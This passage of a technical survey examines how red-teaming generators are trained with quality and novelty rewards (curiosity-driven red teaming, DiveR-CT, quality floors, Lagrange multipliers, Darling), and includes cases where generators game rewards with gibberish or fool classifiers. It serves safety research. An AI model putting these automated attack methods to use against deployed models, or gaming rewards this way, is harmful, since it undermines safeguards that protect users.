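They tried several weights and found that 1.0 worked best for both novelty terms, which they say is probably because those terms range from 0 to 1, like the toxicity score. This explanation only makes sense if the program averages the similarities to earlier prompts. The printed formula for semantic novelty adds them up, so 40,000 earlier prompts with a similarity of 0.1 each would give a sum of 4,000, while the maximum quality score is 1. Anyone who borrows a published weight therefore needs to check the scale of the score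 it multiplies.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Replacing an exact copy with an entirely new prompt can raise the two novelty terms by 2 in total, while turning a failure into a success raises q by at most 1. Real prompts rarely reach these extremes, so the range each score covers during training matters as much as its weight.

### What the method achieved

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, as the generator. They compared their method with four baselines. One was ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in Perez and colleagues' work, and another added Casper and colleagues' diversity term. The other two prompted an untrained generator, one with an instruction alone and the other with examples of earlier successes.

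In the first test, the generator received the first four words of a film review and added at most ten tokens. A version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews then continued the text. In the tests on instruction-following models, the generator received three sample instructions and wrote a fourth.

| Target | Prompts per method | Success rate against the baselines | Diversity against the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
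| GPT-2, film reviews | 100,000 | Similar | Higher |
| GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B | 40,000 | Higher | Higher |
| Vicuna-7B and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 120,000 | Similar overall | Higher |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (images) | 10,000 | Similar | Higher |

They calculated success over every prompt a method generated during training. This suits red teaming, where the generator is only a means of getting prompts. However, a run that explored widely at first and collapsed later could still get a good result.

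The success rate alone would have been misleading for Vicuna-7B. Casper and colleagues' method drew a larger share of toxic replies than the curiosity-driven method, but many of its prompts were exact duplicates. The curiosity-driven method found about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while the baselines found about 500. It didn't necessarily find a hundred times as many faults, because prompts that differ by only a comma are counted separately.

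Ordinary reinforcement learning was also unreliable. In four runs against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that differed only in their random seed, it found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts above the same threshold. Two runs produced effective prompts with little variety, and the other two produced varied prompts that failed. A designer who ran the experiment only once could have concluded either that the method finds effective prompts but lacks variety, or that it makes varied prompts that don't work.

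*DiveR-CT* reports its own runs of both methods, with GPT2-alpaca as the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 88.5% of the time and the curiosity-driven method, with its default weights, 86.8%, a gap smaller than its standard error. The curiosity-driven method was also far more diverse on both measures, with 1 − Self-BLEU rising from 0.037 to 0.570 and mean semantic distance from 0.031 to 0.360.

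### Why novelty can raise success

The higher success rates on GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B surprised Hong and colleagues, because the extra terms reward something other than success. They hypothesise that effective prompts are hard to find in these tasks, so better exploration helps the generator find more of them.

Novelty rewards could help early in a run, when successes are rare. In *DiveR-CT*, about one in a thousand of the untrained generator's prompts succeeds. At that rate, a batch of 128 prompts has a 12% chance of containing at least one success. In most batches, the quality scores are all low and give the training little to reinforce. The novelty scores still differ from prompt to prompt, so they push the generator to try other things. Once it finds a prompt that works, the quality score can reinforce it, and the novelty score then discourages the generator from repeating it endlessly.

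This hypothesis fits the film-review results, since several methods already succeeded there and novelty made little difference to the success rate. It also fits the two runs against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in which ordinary reinforcement learning never found effective prompts. But Hong and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by removing the novelty reward once the generator had found its first successes.

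If the account is right, a diversity reward may improve quality early in a run and reduce it later, and a fixed weight can't adjust for this change.

### Why the simpler settings were not enough

In the film-review test, Hong and colleagues tried adjusting the KL penalty, which every run already has, instead of adding novelty rewards. A stronger penalty gave more diversity but less success, and none of the weights they tried matched the curiosity-driven method on both. The reference model writes varied text but isn't good at provoking toxic replies, so staying close to it helps only with diversity.

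They also raised the sampling temperature of ordinary reinforcement learning from 0.7 to as high as 2.0. Diversity increased but stayed well below that of the curiosity-driven method at 0.7.

Testing the added terms one at a time gave a similar result. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved the success rate and embedding diversity but did not affect Self-BLEU. The word-novelty reward improved both diversity measures, even though it doesn't directly reward embedding diversity. All three terms together gave the most diversity, with a success rate similar to the other combinations.

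### Why entropy pulls towards gibberish

The entropy bonus was harmless at small weights, but the success rate dropped considerably when Hong and colleagues raised its weight to 1.0. The number of possible prompts helps explain the drop.

Suppose the generator has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, close to GPT-2's, and produces prompts ten tokens long. It can produce 50,000^10 different prompts, or about 10^47. If about 20 tokens would plausibly continue the text at each step, 20^10 of those prompts are plausible, or about 10^13. This is far more than any run could produce, but only about one in 10^34 of all possible prompts.

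The highest entropy a generator can reach over a set of strings is the logarithm of the number of strings, which it reaches by giving each one the same probability. This maximum is about 30 for the plausible prompts alone and about 108 for all strings, nearly all of which are nonsense.

| Entropy weight | Bonus for plausible prompts only | Bonus for all strings | Advantage of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
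| 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 108 | 78 |

The quality score can add at most 1 to the reward. With an entropy weight of 0.01, that is just enough for an effective, plausible prompt to score higher than random tokens. With a weight of 1.0, random tokens score higher even when the prompt gets the maximum quality score.

The KL penalty should oppose this, since the reference model rarely writes nonsense, but its weight here is tiny. If the reference model gives each implausible token a probability of one in a million, a generator that chooses all its tokens at random would have a KL divergence of about 30. With β at 0.001, the penalty is 0.03, much smaller than the entropy advantage of 0.78.

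The calculation gives the direction of the pull but doesn't predict the weight at which a real run goes wrong. It implies that nonsense should earn more reward at any entropy weight above about 0.013, but Hong and colleagues saw little change in quality below 1.0. Their training started from a model that already wrote fluently and changed it in small steps. They also limited sampling to the most probable tokens, which together held 92% of the probability, so the generator seldom wrote the random strings that the bonus would have reinforced.

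Restrictions on which parts of the model can change may matter too. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several red-teaming methods on shared code, with GPT-2 as both generator and target. When they removed the KL penalty from curiosity-driven red teaming, its combined score for toxicity and novelty hardly changed. The score fell sharply when they also removed low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They conclude that both are necessary, but this comparison supports only the weaker claim that the generator needs some restraint, because it doesn't show the effect of removing low-rank adaptation alone.

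Novelty rewards have a similar pull towards nonsense, because the supply of new random strings never runs out.

### Why a good weight may not transfer

Hong and colleagues warn that novelty can dominate the objective. They say designers must tune its weight, and that the right value can depend on the model or task. But their own weights worked for several targets without changes.

*DiveR-CT* tested the default weights on two chat models with stronger safety training, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The curiosity-driven method's attack success rate fell sharply, although its prompts remained diverse.

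The invented example shows why a resistant target would have this effect. If the new target halves all three quality scores and leaves the diversity scores alone, B wins only for w between about 0.19 and 0.5. At w = 0.6, which was well inside the old range, the gibberish now scores 0.75 and B scores 0.70, because the quality scores are smaller while the weight on diversity is the same.

This test shows that the default weights transferred badly, but it doesn't show that every fixed weight would have failed. DiveR-CT left the curiosity-driven method at its default weights but chose its own method's success threshold to match the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. Retuning the weight for each Llama model might have worked better, though it would have required extra training runs.

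Retuning also has problems. The same researchers lowered the success weight for comparisons on GPT2-alpaca and left the novelty weights at 1.0. Reducing the success weight to 0.4 has the same effect as multiplying every other weight by 2.5. The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs.

| Weight on success | Attack success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Mean semantic distance | Semantic Vendi |
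|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.8% ± 1.3 | 0.570 ± 0.056 | 0.360 ± 0.024 | 0.076 ± 0.012 |
| 0.4 | 69.2% ± 2.8 | 0.802 ± 0.021 | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 0.084 ± 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 44.4% ± 5.5 | 0.829 ± 0.020 | 0.355 ± 0.040 | 0.083 ± 0.017 |

The success rate changes unevenly with the weight. Reducing the weight from 1.0 to 0.4 lowers the success rate by about 18 percentage points, and the much smaller step from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers it by another 25. Someone who needed a success rate of 60% would have to find the weight by trial and error.

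The diversity columns are more worrying because the wording became more varied as success fell by half, but neither semantic measure changed by more than its error. The extra weight on novelty seems to have produced little besides new wording. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, describes the same problem in the reinforcement-learning methods it tested. A generator could satisfy their diversity terms by rewording a few attack strategies, and its estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing during training.

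Changing the diversity formula also means finding a new weight. DiveR-CT gave the curiosity-driven method a novelty reward based on the 16 nearest neighbours and kept the success weight at 0.4. The success rate was 48.1%, compared with 69.2% under the original formula. The new formula may well be better, but at the old weight it influenced training more than the original did.

A more recent experiment with a larger generator had mixed results. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and gave equal weights to success and diversity. In one configuration, the diversity term slightly reduced success on the kinds of fault used in training, but it raised success on other kinds and made the successful prompts more varied. In the configuration that had worked best without a diversity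 term, adding one made training collapse, with extremely low success rates. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse, but they suggest that further tuning might fix it. They ran each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

Two features of their reward could make it fragile. They measured diversity as distance from a fixed set of prompts written by the untrained model, so repeating an unusual prompt never reduced its reward. They also say both configurations gave 0.2 for success and 0 for failure, although another appendix lists 1.0 for success in the one that collapsed. With 0.2, an attack could make up for failing by lowering its average cosine similarity to the fixed set by 0.2. Neither feature explains why only one configuration worked, but they show that a designer can infer little from equal weights about which term will drive the training.

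Hong and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights automatically during training, or using an algorithm that puts the main reward first and pursues novelty only after that.

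## Setting a quality floor and maximising diversity above it

A designer often knows how good the outputs need to be, but not which weight will produce that quality. The alternative is to write the requirement into the objective:

maximise E[d] subject to E[q] ≥ f,

where f is the quality floor, here the lowest average quality the designer will accept. Quality above the floor earns nothing extra, which leaves room for more diversity. This is a constrained optimisation problem. The standard way to solve one is to turn it back into a weighted sum, but with a weight that changes during training.

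### How a multiplier enforces the floor

The weighted sum is

E[d] + λ·(E[q] − f),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or positive. Training changes the generator to raise this expression and changes λ to lower it. If average quality is below the floor, the bracket is negative and a larger λ lowers the total, so λ rises. If average quality is above the floor, λ falls. Because f is a constant, each output's reward is in effect d + λq, which ranks outputs exactly as the fixed-weight reward q + w·d does when w = 1/λ.

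Of the three invented prompts from earlier, A is repeated but effective (q = 0.95, d = 0.1), B is new and effective (q = 0.80, d = 0.5), and C is new gibberish (q = 0.30, d = 1.0). Suppose the quality floor is 0.7.

| λ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.90 | 1.15 | C wins, quality heads for 0.3, λ rises |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.30 | B and C tie |
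| 1.5 | 1.525 | 1.70 | 1.45 | B wins, quality heads for 0.8, λ falls |

λ moves towards 1 whether it starts above or below it, so the designer doesn't need to know this value in advance. If a more resistant target halved all three quality scores and the designer halved the floor to match, λ would move to 2 without retuning.

The multiplier also measures how much the floor limits diversity. At λ = 1, lowering the floor by 0.01 allows about 0.01 more average diversity. When the multiplier is near zero, the floor has almost no effect on diversity. If the multiplier keeps rising, the generator probably can't reach the floor, and the run turns into ordinary quality-only training, with its risk of collapse.

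### The objective and update rule in DiveR-CT

*DiveR-CT* applies this idea to red teaming. It argues that a red team has little reason to prefer a reply scored 0.96 for toxicity to one scored 0.83, because the classifier is imperfect and people might even find the lower-scored reply more toxic.

The method keeps most of the curiosity-driven reward, with semantic novelty based on the 16 nearest neighbours, but removes the toxicity score from the reward sum and sets a minimum for its average instead. It treats the gibberish score the same way, with a separate multiplier.

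After each batch of prompts, the toxicity multiplier changes by the rule

new λ = λ·exp(η·λ·(f − mean toxicity)),

where η is a learning rate of 0.2 and λ starts at 1. If the batch has a mean toxicity of 0.5 and the floor is 0.7, the exponent is 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the new multiplier is exp(0.04), or about 1.041. If the mean were 0.8, the exponent would be −0.02 and the multiplier would fall to about 0.980. The program also applies some momentum, which this calculation leaves out.

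The exponential keeps the multiplier λ positive. Because λ also appears inside the exponential, it changes by a larger percentage when it is already high. A shortfall of 0.2 raises a λ of 5 by 22% but a λ of 0.1 by 0.4%.

Almost no prompts succeed at the start of a run, so the shortfall is nearly the whole floor. With a floor of 0.7, λ reaches 10, the cap in the published settings, in about eight updates. This fits the paper's report that λ rose quickly to its cap and stayed above the chart's range for roughly the first 200 steps.

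The program divides every weight by 1 plus the sum of the multipliers, so a large multiplier does not make the training steps larger. With λ at 10 and the gibberish multiplier at 1, toxicity gets 10/12 of the total weight and the diversity terms get 1/12. Early in a run, most of the weight is therefore on success, although the diversity terms may still guide the generator while nearly every prompt fails.

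### Results at matched success rates

The researchers used GPT2-alpaca as the generator and a frozen copy of it as the target, on the same task Hong and colleagues used to test instruction-following models. They ran their method with floors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, then lowered the success weight in the curiosity-driven method until its success rates were similar. The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs. Higher values mean more diversity, and the Vendi scores are on the paper's own scale.

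| Method | Attack success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Word-sequence Vendi | Mean semantic distance | Semantic Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 88.5% ± 1.4 | 0.037 ± 0.014 | 0.004 ± 0.000 | 0.031 ± 0.007 | 0.010 ± 0.000 |
| Fixed weights, success weight 1.0 | 86.8% ± 1.3 | 0.570 ± 0.056 | 0.526 ± 0.154 | 0.360 ± 0.024 | 0.076 ± 0.012 |
| Floor of 0.9 | 86.9% ± 0.7 | 0.746 ± 0.047 | 0.728 ± 0.106 | 0.378 ± 0.012 | 0.110 ± 0.011 |
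| Fixed weights, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% ± 2.8 | 0.802 ± 0.021 | 0.559 ± 0.149 | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 0.084 ± 0.004 |
| Floor of 0.7 | 68.6% ± 0.5 | 0.834 ± 0.024 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 |
| Fixed weights, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% ± 5.5 | 0.829 ± 0.020 | 0.767 ± 0.113 | 0.355 ± 0.040 | 0.083 ± 0.017 |
| Floor of 0.5 | 48.5% ± 0.3 | 0.843 ± 0.016 | 0.969 ± 0.010 | 0.402 ± 0.010 | 0.128 ± 0.005 |

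The floor method has a higher average than fixed weights in all twelve comparisons, but many of the gaps are small relative to their errors. Semantic Vendi is the only measure on which the gap exceeds two standard errors at every success level. The advantage in Self-BLEU is clear at the 0.9 floor but almost disappears at the two lower floors.

According to an appendix, the floor method consistently beats the baselines on additional measures that count unique word sequences. The appendix's own figures contradict this at the middle success level, where 67.3% of three-word sequences were unique with fixed weights and 64.8% with the floor. The evidence for the method is therefore stronger for diversity of content than for diversity of wording.

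The main table can't show how much of the gain comes from the floor, because the two methods also used different novelty rewards. The paper's ablations, which change one component at a time, allow a fairer comparison.

| Novelty reward | Control of success | Attack success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Mean semantic distance | Semantic Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All history | Fixed weight | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
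| All history | Floor of 0.7 | 69.2% | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| 16 neighbours | Fixed weight | 48.1% | 0.834 | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| 16 neighbours | Floor of 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

With the novelty reward held constant, the floor raised semantic Vendi by 0.033 in one pair of versions and 0.026 in the other, each more than three standard errors. Self-BLEU hardly changed. The versions in each pair also handle gibberish differently, but turning the gibberish constraint back into an ordinary reward made little difference in a separate run. With only three runs of each version, this is modest evidence for the floor, but it is better than the headline comparison.

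Accepting a lower success rate added little variety of content under either method. Mean semantic distance hardly changed when the researchers cut the fixed success weight, and lowering the floor from 0.9 to 0.5 raised it only from 0.378 to 0.402, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. The other measures improved mostly as the floor fell from 0.9 to 0.7, so a designer with a similar target would have little reason to go lower.

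The floor makes the success rate easier to control. The rate varied less between runs, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points against 1.3 to 5.5 for fixed weights, and it was close to the chosen floor. This match is partly luck, because the floor applies to the mean toxicity score, while the success rate counts replies that score above 0.5. A mean of 0.7 is compatible with any success rate from 40% to 100%. The two probably agree here because the classifier gives most replies a score near 0 or 1.

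The researchers also tested whether the prompts could help repair the target. They paired successful prompts from each method with refusals, mixed them with ordinary instruction data and fine-tuned the target on the mixture. On three red-teaming benchmarks, models trained on the floor method's prompts resisted attacks best, followed by those trained on curiosity-driven prompts and then those trained on prompts from quality-only training. The models' general abilities did not suffer. Resistance to attacks after fine-tuning is closer to what a red team wants than any diversity score, but the comparison is between whole methods, so the floor's own effect can't be isolated.

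### Why success swings around the floor

In DiveR-CT's runs, mean toxicity swings around the floor, and the multiplier follows with a short delay. When toxicity falls below the floor, the multiplier grows until the generator returns to effective prompts. The multiplier is still high when toxicity reaches the floor again, so toxicity overshoots. Then the multiplier falls, novelty gains influence, and toxicity drops.

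The invented example shows why such swings are hard to avoid. At λ = 1, B and C earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any mixture of them over another. A slightly higher multiplier favours B alone, and a slightly lower one favours C alone. The average stays near the floor only because the multiplier keeps moving. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) similarly note that fixing the weights at the optimal multipliers doesn't guarantee that training will reach the right solution.

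*DiveR-CT* argues that the swings help a red team, because the team's goal is to collect prompts, not to produce a generator. On this account, each dip in success is a small reset that moves the generator away from prompts that already succeed. When the multiplier pushes it back towards success, familiar topics earn lower novelty rewards, so it shifts to new ones.

The researchers didn't test this directly. To do so, they would have needed a run with a steadier multiplier and the same average success. They tried multiplier learning rates of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 and found minimal differences in diversity. A slower rate should change the swings considerably, so this result gives the idea little support. But a floor method with a constant multiplier is a fixed-weight method, so if the floor produces more diversity at the same success rate, it is probably because the weight changes during the run.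 Those changes could help because of resets, or because the best weight changes as new effective prompts get harder to find.

The swings are less worrying in red teaming, at least in theory. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that the usual guarantee for this kind of training covers the average of all the generators over a run, not the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) treats this as a serious weakness, because developers can't average the parameters of a large model. But a red team that keeps every successful prompt from a run has already pooled the outputs of all those generators. The guarantee still applies only loosely, because it assumes fixed rewards and direct control over output probabilities, and novelty rewards change with every batch.

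The swings are a problem for a generator that will serve users, because training may stop at the bottom of one. The designer can measure several saved versions after training and keep one that meets the floor. Letting the multiplier respond quickly also helps. Moskovitz and colleagues found that with too much momentum, the multiplier stayed high long after the model had met a constraint, so they used a momentum of 0.1, the same value as in *DiveR-CT*.

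*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost is over its limit. Applied to the invented example, the objective would be

E[d] − ρ·max(0, f − E[q]).

Letting quality fall 0.01 below the floor gains 0.01 of diversity but adds a penalty of 0.01ρ, so with any ρ above 1, going below the floor lowers the total reward. The designer needs a large enough ρ but doesn't have to find an exact value.

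### A floor on the average lets bad outputs through

A floor on average quality does not guarantee the quality of any single output. In the invented example, the best mixture under a mean floor of 0.7 is 80% B and 20% C. Its average quality is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70, and its average diversity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. B alone has a diversity of 0.5, so the whole gain comes from adding C, which is gibberish. The mixture still meets the floor because B's quality is high enough to offset C's.

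If the floor of 0.7 applies to each output instead, C is ruled out and B wins because it is more diverse than A. A floor on each output can also select compromises that no fixed weight can reach. In the earlier example, a fourth prompt, with a quality of 0.55 and a diversity of 0.7, did not earn the highest reward at any weight. With a floor of 0.55 on the mean, an even mixture of B and C beats the fourth prompt with a diversity of 0.75, but the fourth prompt wins if that floor applies to each output.

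A red team can discard its failed prompts, which limits the harm but also removes the gain in diversity. Without C, the remaining prompts have a diversity of 0.5, the same as under a floor on each output, but there are a fifth fewer of them.

*DiveR-CT* first writes its constraints as if they applied to every prompt and reply, but enforces them only on average, on the grounds that red teaming has no strict output requirements. With a floor of 0.7, nearly a third of its prompts failed, and those prompts still received novelty rewards. Averaging also weakens the case for a floor. A reply scored 0.96 contributes more to the average than one scored 0.83, so training still rewards the higher score whenever the multiplier is above zero. Treating the two replies equally would require a floor on each output.

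Work on safer chatbots has run into the same problem. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, maximises helpfulness while limiting the expected harm of the responses. In a comparison in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe when Safe RLHF training ended, because very safe responses had compensated for unsafe ones. The paper's own method left only a few unsafe. It counts only violations, so safe responses can't offset them. As a quality floor, its constraint would read

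E[max(0, f − q)] = 0.

C falls short of 0.7 by 0.4 and B doesn't fall short at all, so the mixture of 80% B and 20% C has an average shortfall of 0.08 and fails the test.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies its limit to the average and warns that enforcing it on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, making the optimisation brittle. The rectified method partly avoids this objection because it averages the shortfalls instead of constraining the single worst output. But a language model ordinarily gives every string some probability, so it can't reduce the average shortfall to exactly zero, and a multiplier enforcing that limit would keep rising indefinitely. A more workable rule would allow a few failures, for example by letting up to 5% of outputs fall below 0.7. In the invented example, that allows 5% C and an average diversity of 0.525.

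Even if a floor on the mean score holds in training, it may not hold afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit, and builds on a framework that gives a probabilistic guarantee. Some of the uncertainty is sampling error. If every score is 0 or 1 and the true mean is 0.7, the mean of a batch of 256 outputs has a standard error of about 0.03. Someone who needs to be confident of a mean of 0.7 should set the training floor slightly higher and test the finished generator on a fresh sample.

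### Taking the limit from a quality-only model

In DiveR-CT, the designer chooses the quality floor, while other methods derive it from a measurement. The right measurement depends on why the designer wants variety.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studies video games in which a program earns a novelty reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward helps when points are rare but distracts the program when they are easy to find. The paper's method, EIPO, requires the program to earn as many points as the best program trained on points alone. Nobody knows that score in advance, so EIPO trains a second program on points alone alongside the first and uses its score as a minimum that changes during training.

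The main program's reward is

(1 + α)·(points) + (novelty),

where α is the Lagrange multiplier. It rises when the main program earns fewer points than its points-only partner and falls when it earns more. The two programs share part of their network, and each trains on games played by the other, so that EIPO doesn't have to collect two sets of games at every step.

In a small test world, a program earned points for reaching a goal at the top, while objects scattered at random along a bottom corridor were an endless source of novelty. With a fixed novelty weight, the program wandered in the corridor and did worse than one trained on points alone. Under EIPO, α fell for about the first half-million steps, which favoured exploration, and rose once the program had found the goal.

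Chen and colleagues then ran 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. They estimated that the fixed novelty weight had a 0.49 probability of beating points-only training, no better than chance, while EIPO had a 0.65 probability (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a schedule that steadily reduced the novelty weight. In most games α rose over time, but in some it fell late in training, so no single schedule would have matched these changes across games.

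The method still has settings that need tuning. When Chen and colleagues switched to a different novelty reward but kept the same starting value and step size for α, the gains were less consistent.

EIPO's limit suits games, where novelty is only a means of finding points. It would be too strict for a red team that wants variety for its own sake, because it permits only diversity that doesn't lower quality. In the invented example, quality-only training reaches 0.95 by repeating A, so a floor of 0.95 would leave A as the only choice. The limit is also only as reliable as the quality score. If the quality-only model has learned to fool the classifier, the diverse model has to match its inflated score.

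Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, use a slightly looser limit for language models. They take the average reward of a model trained in the usual way, with a KL penalty, and ask for the highest entropy at that level of quality. The penalty normally keeps the usual model below the maximum reward, which leaves some room for variety. The solution gives each output a probability proportional to

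exp(λ·quality).

This formula leaves out the reference model's probability, which the formula for ordinary training with a KL penalty includes, so equally good outputs become equally likely.

Dropping the reference probability also removes the protection against nonsense. Nonsense strings outnumbered plausible ones by about 10^34 to one in the earlier calculation for ten-token prompts. If nonsense scores 0 and plausible text scores 1, λ has to exceed about 78 before plausible text gets even half the probability. A second version of the method therefore adds a limit on KL divergence, which brings back the reference probability raised to a power between 0 and 1. That power is about 0.71 with the published settings. If the reference model writes one of two equally good outputs 100 times as often as the other, the trained model writes it about 27 times as often.

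Pan and colleagues trained four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on human-style preference data, and used GPT-4o to grade the quality of their answers on a conversation benchmark. Both versions produced more diverse answers than ordinary training in every setting. However, the researchers set the weight λ by hand and kept it fixed. Their formula was well motivated, since they derived it using a quality floor, but in practice the training did not measure average quality and adjust λ to keep it above that floor.

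### Taking the limit from a held-out score

Moskovitz and colleagues set their limits at the points where the proxies stop being useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two proxies. One measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the model on an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity, which they did not reward in training.

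When they maximised either proxy alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A proxy's value when the evaluation score peaks is its "proxy point". Because the two proxies were correlated, the pair of values that gave the highest evaluation score differed from the two separate proxy points. Limits based on that pair worked better than limits based on the separate points.

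They then compared several ways of using these limits. The best kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each proxy exactly at its limit. The multipliers in this method can be negative, which pushes a proxy back down when it overshoots. Treating the limits as minimums did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score drifted past its limit. Maximising both proxies under a ceiling was unstable and did worse still. The exact-limit method also held up better than fixed weights when they trained both for three times as long as planned.

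When the limits were 10% too low, the model improved quickly but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. Setting them 10% too high let training push the proxies past their useful range, and the evaluation score worsened. The researchers used ten preliminary runs to find the right limits, the same number they allowed for tuning the fixed weights. They also tried adjusting the limits during a single, longer run, based on occasional evaluations. This worked well, though they caution that good limits were fairly easy to find in this problem.

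This test used one small model and one dataset, and no people judged the results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) would be misleading as evidence of wider success, since it uses the method only as a baseline. It adapts the method to a single learned reward model and finds the method's limit by plotting scores against a separate gold model. In both cases, the designer needs an evaluation that is better than the proxy and has to run it repeatedly.

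The same reasoning applies to the diversity score, because a quality floor limits how far quality can fall but training still pushes the diversity score as high as it will go. If a held-out measure of diversity peaks while the rewarded score keeps rising, a designer could cap the rewarded score at the value it had when the held-out measure peaked. *DiveR-CT* did not try this, and Moskovitz and colleagues constrained only measures of quality, so this remains untested for diversity.

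## Paying for diversity only when the output is good

A quality floor on the average lets a generator earn diversity rewards with gibberish, as long as its better outputs make up the difference. To prevent this, a designer can make the reward for diversity depend on the quality of the same output. The simplest way is to multiply the two scores. A gate instead pays for diversity only if the output passes a quality test. A cap doesn't check quality at all, but it limits how much a bad output can gain by being unusual. The three rules are

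- product: q·d
- gate: q + w·d if q is at least g, otherwise q
- cap: q + w·min(d, c)

where g is the pass mark and c is the highest diversity score that still earns a reward.

The table applies them, with w = 1, to the three invented prompts. A is repeated but effective, B is new and effective, and C is new gibberish. In the last row, C has a slightly higher quality score.

| Output | q | d | Plain sum | Product | Gate at 0.7 | Cap at 0.65 |
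|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.095 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| C, higher quality | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.10 |

Multiplying quality by diversity gives B a higher score than C at C's original quality. But C is twice as diverse as B, so it needs only half of B's quality to match B's score. With a quality of 0.45, C scores higher than B even though it is gibberish.

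With the gate, neither version of C gets a diversity reward at any weight. B still beats A only if w is above 0.375, but a large w no longer favours gibberish. The cap works less well, because the original C overtakes B once w exceeds about 3.3.

All of this depends on an accurate quality score. If the classifier mistakenly gives C a quality of 0.75, C passes the gate and gets a reward of 1.75, the highest of all.

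### Multiplying the two scores

Scaling all the quality scores by the same factor doesn't change how the products rank. If a more resistant target halves all three quality scores, the products also halve and B still wins. With a fixed weight of 0.6, the same change made gibberish the winner.

However, the product depends on where zero lies on the quality scale. Adding 1 to every quality score changes the products to 0.195, 0.90 and 1.30, so C wins. Subtracting 1 makes them −0.005, −0.10 and −0.70, and A wins because its low diversity keeps its loss small. This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The designer needs to convert such scores to a scale on which zero means worthless before multiplying.

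Darling, a method from Li and colleagues, multiplies an answer's quality by the share of other answers to the same prompt that differ from it in meaning, with that share rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers preferred multiplying to adding because a sum would require choosing a weight and matching the two scales.

When quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, multiplying it by diversity also gives wrong answers no reward, however unusual they are. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. Three are correct and use the same method, a fourth is correct and uses another, and the other four are wrong and differ from everything else. Each of the three similar answers differs from five of the other seven, so its reward is 5/7, or 0.71. The unusual correct answer gets 1, and the wrong answers get 0. The average reward is 0.39, so all four correct answers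 are above average, but the unusual one has almost twice the advantage of the three similar ones.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 10,000 requests from real users. Their method, Darling, modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO normally also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Darling omits this step.

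The table gives results for the smaller model. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4o judges the model's answers against another model's, with an adjustment for length. NoveltyBench counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
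| Quality only, without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality times diversity (Darling) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling also beat two other methods that encourage variety. One learns from pairs that contrast a varied good answer with a repetitive poor one, and it reached a 43.5% win rate with 4.34 distinct answers. The other gives improbable answers a higher reward, and it reached 45.6% with 3.53. Compared with quality-only training, Darling raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate from 73.3% to 80.4% and its number of distinct answers from 2.31 to 4.26.

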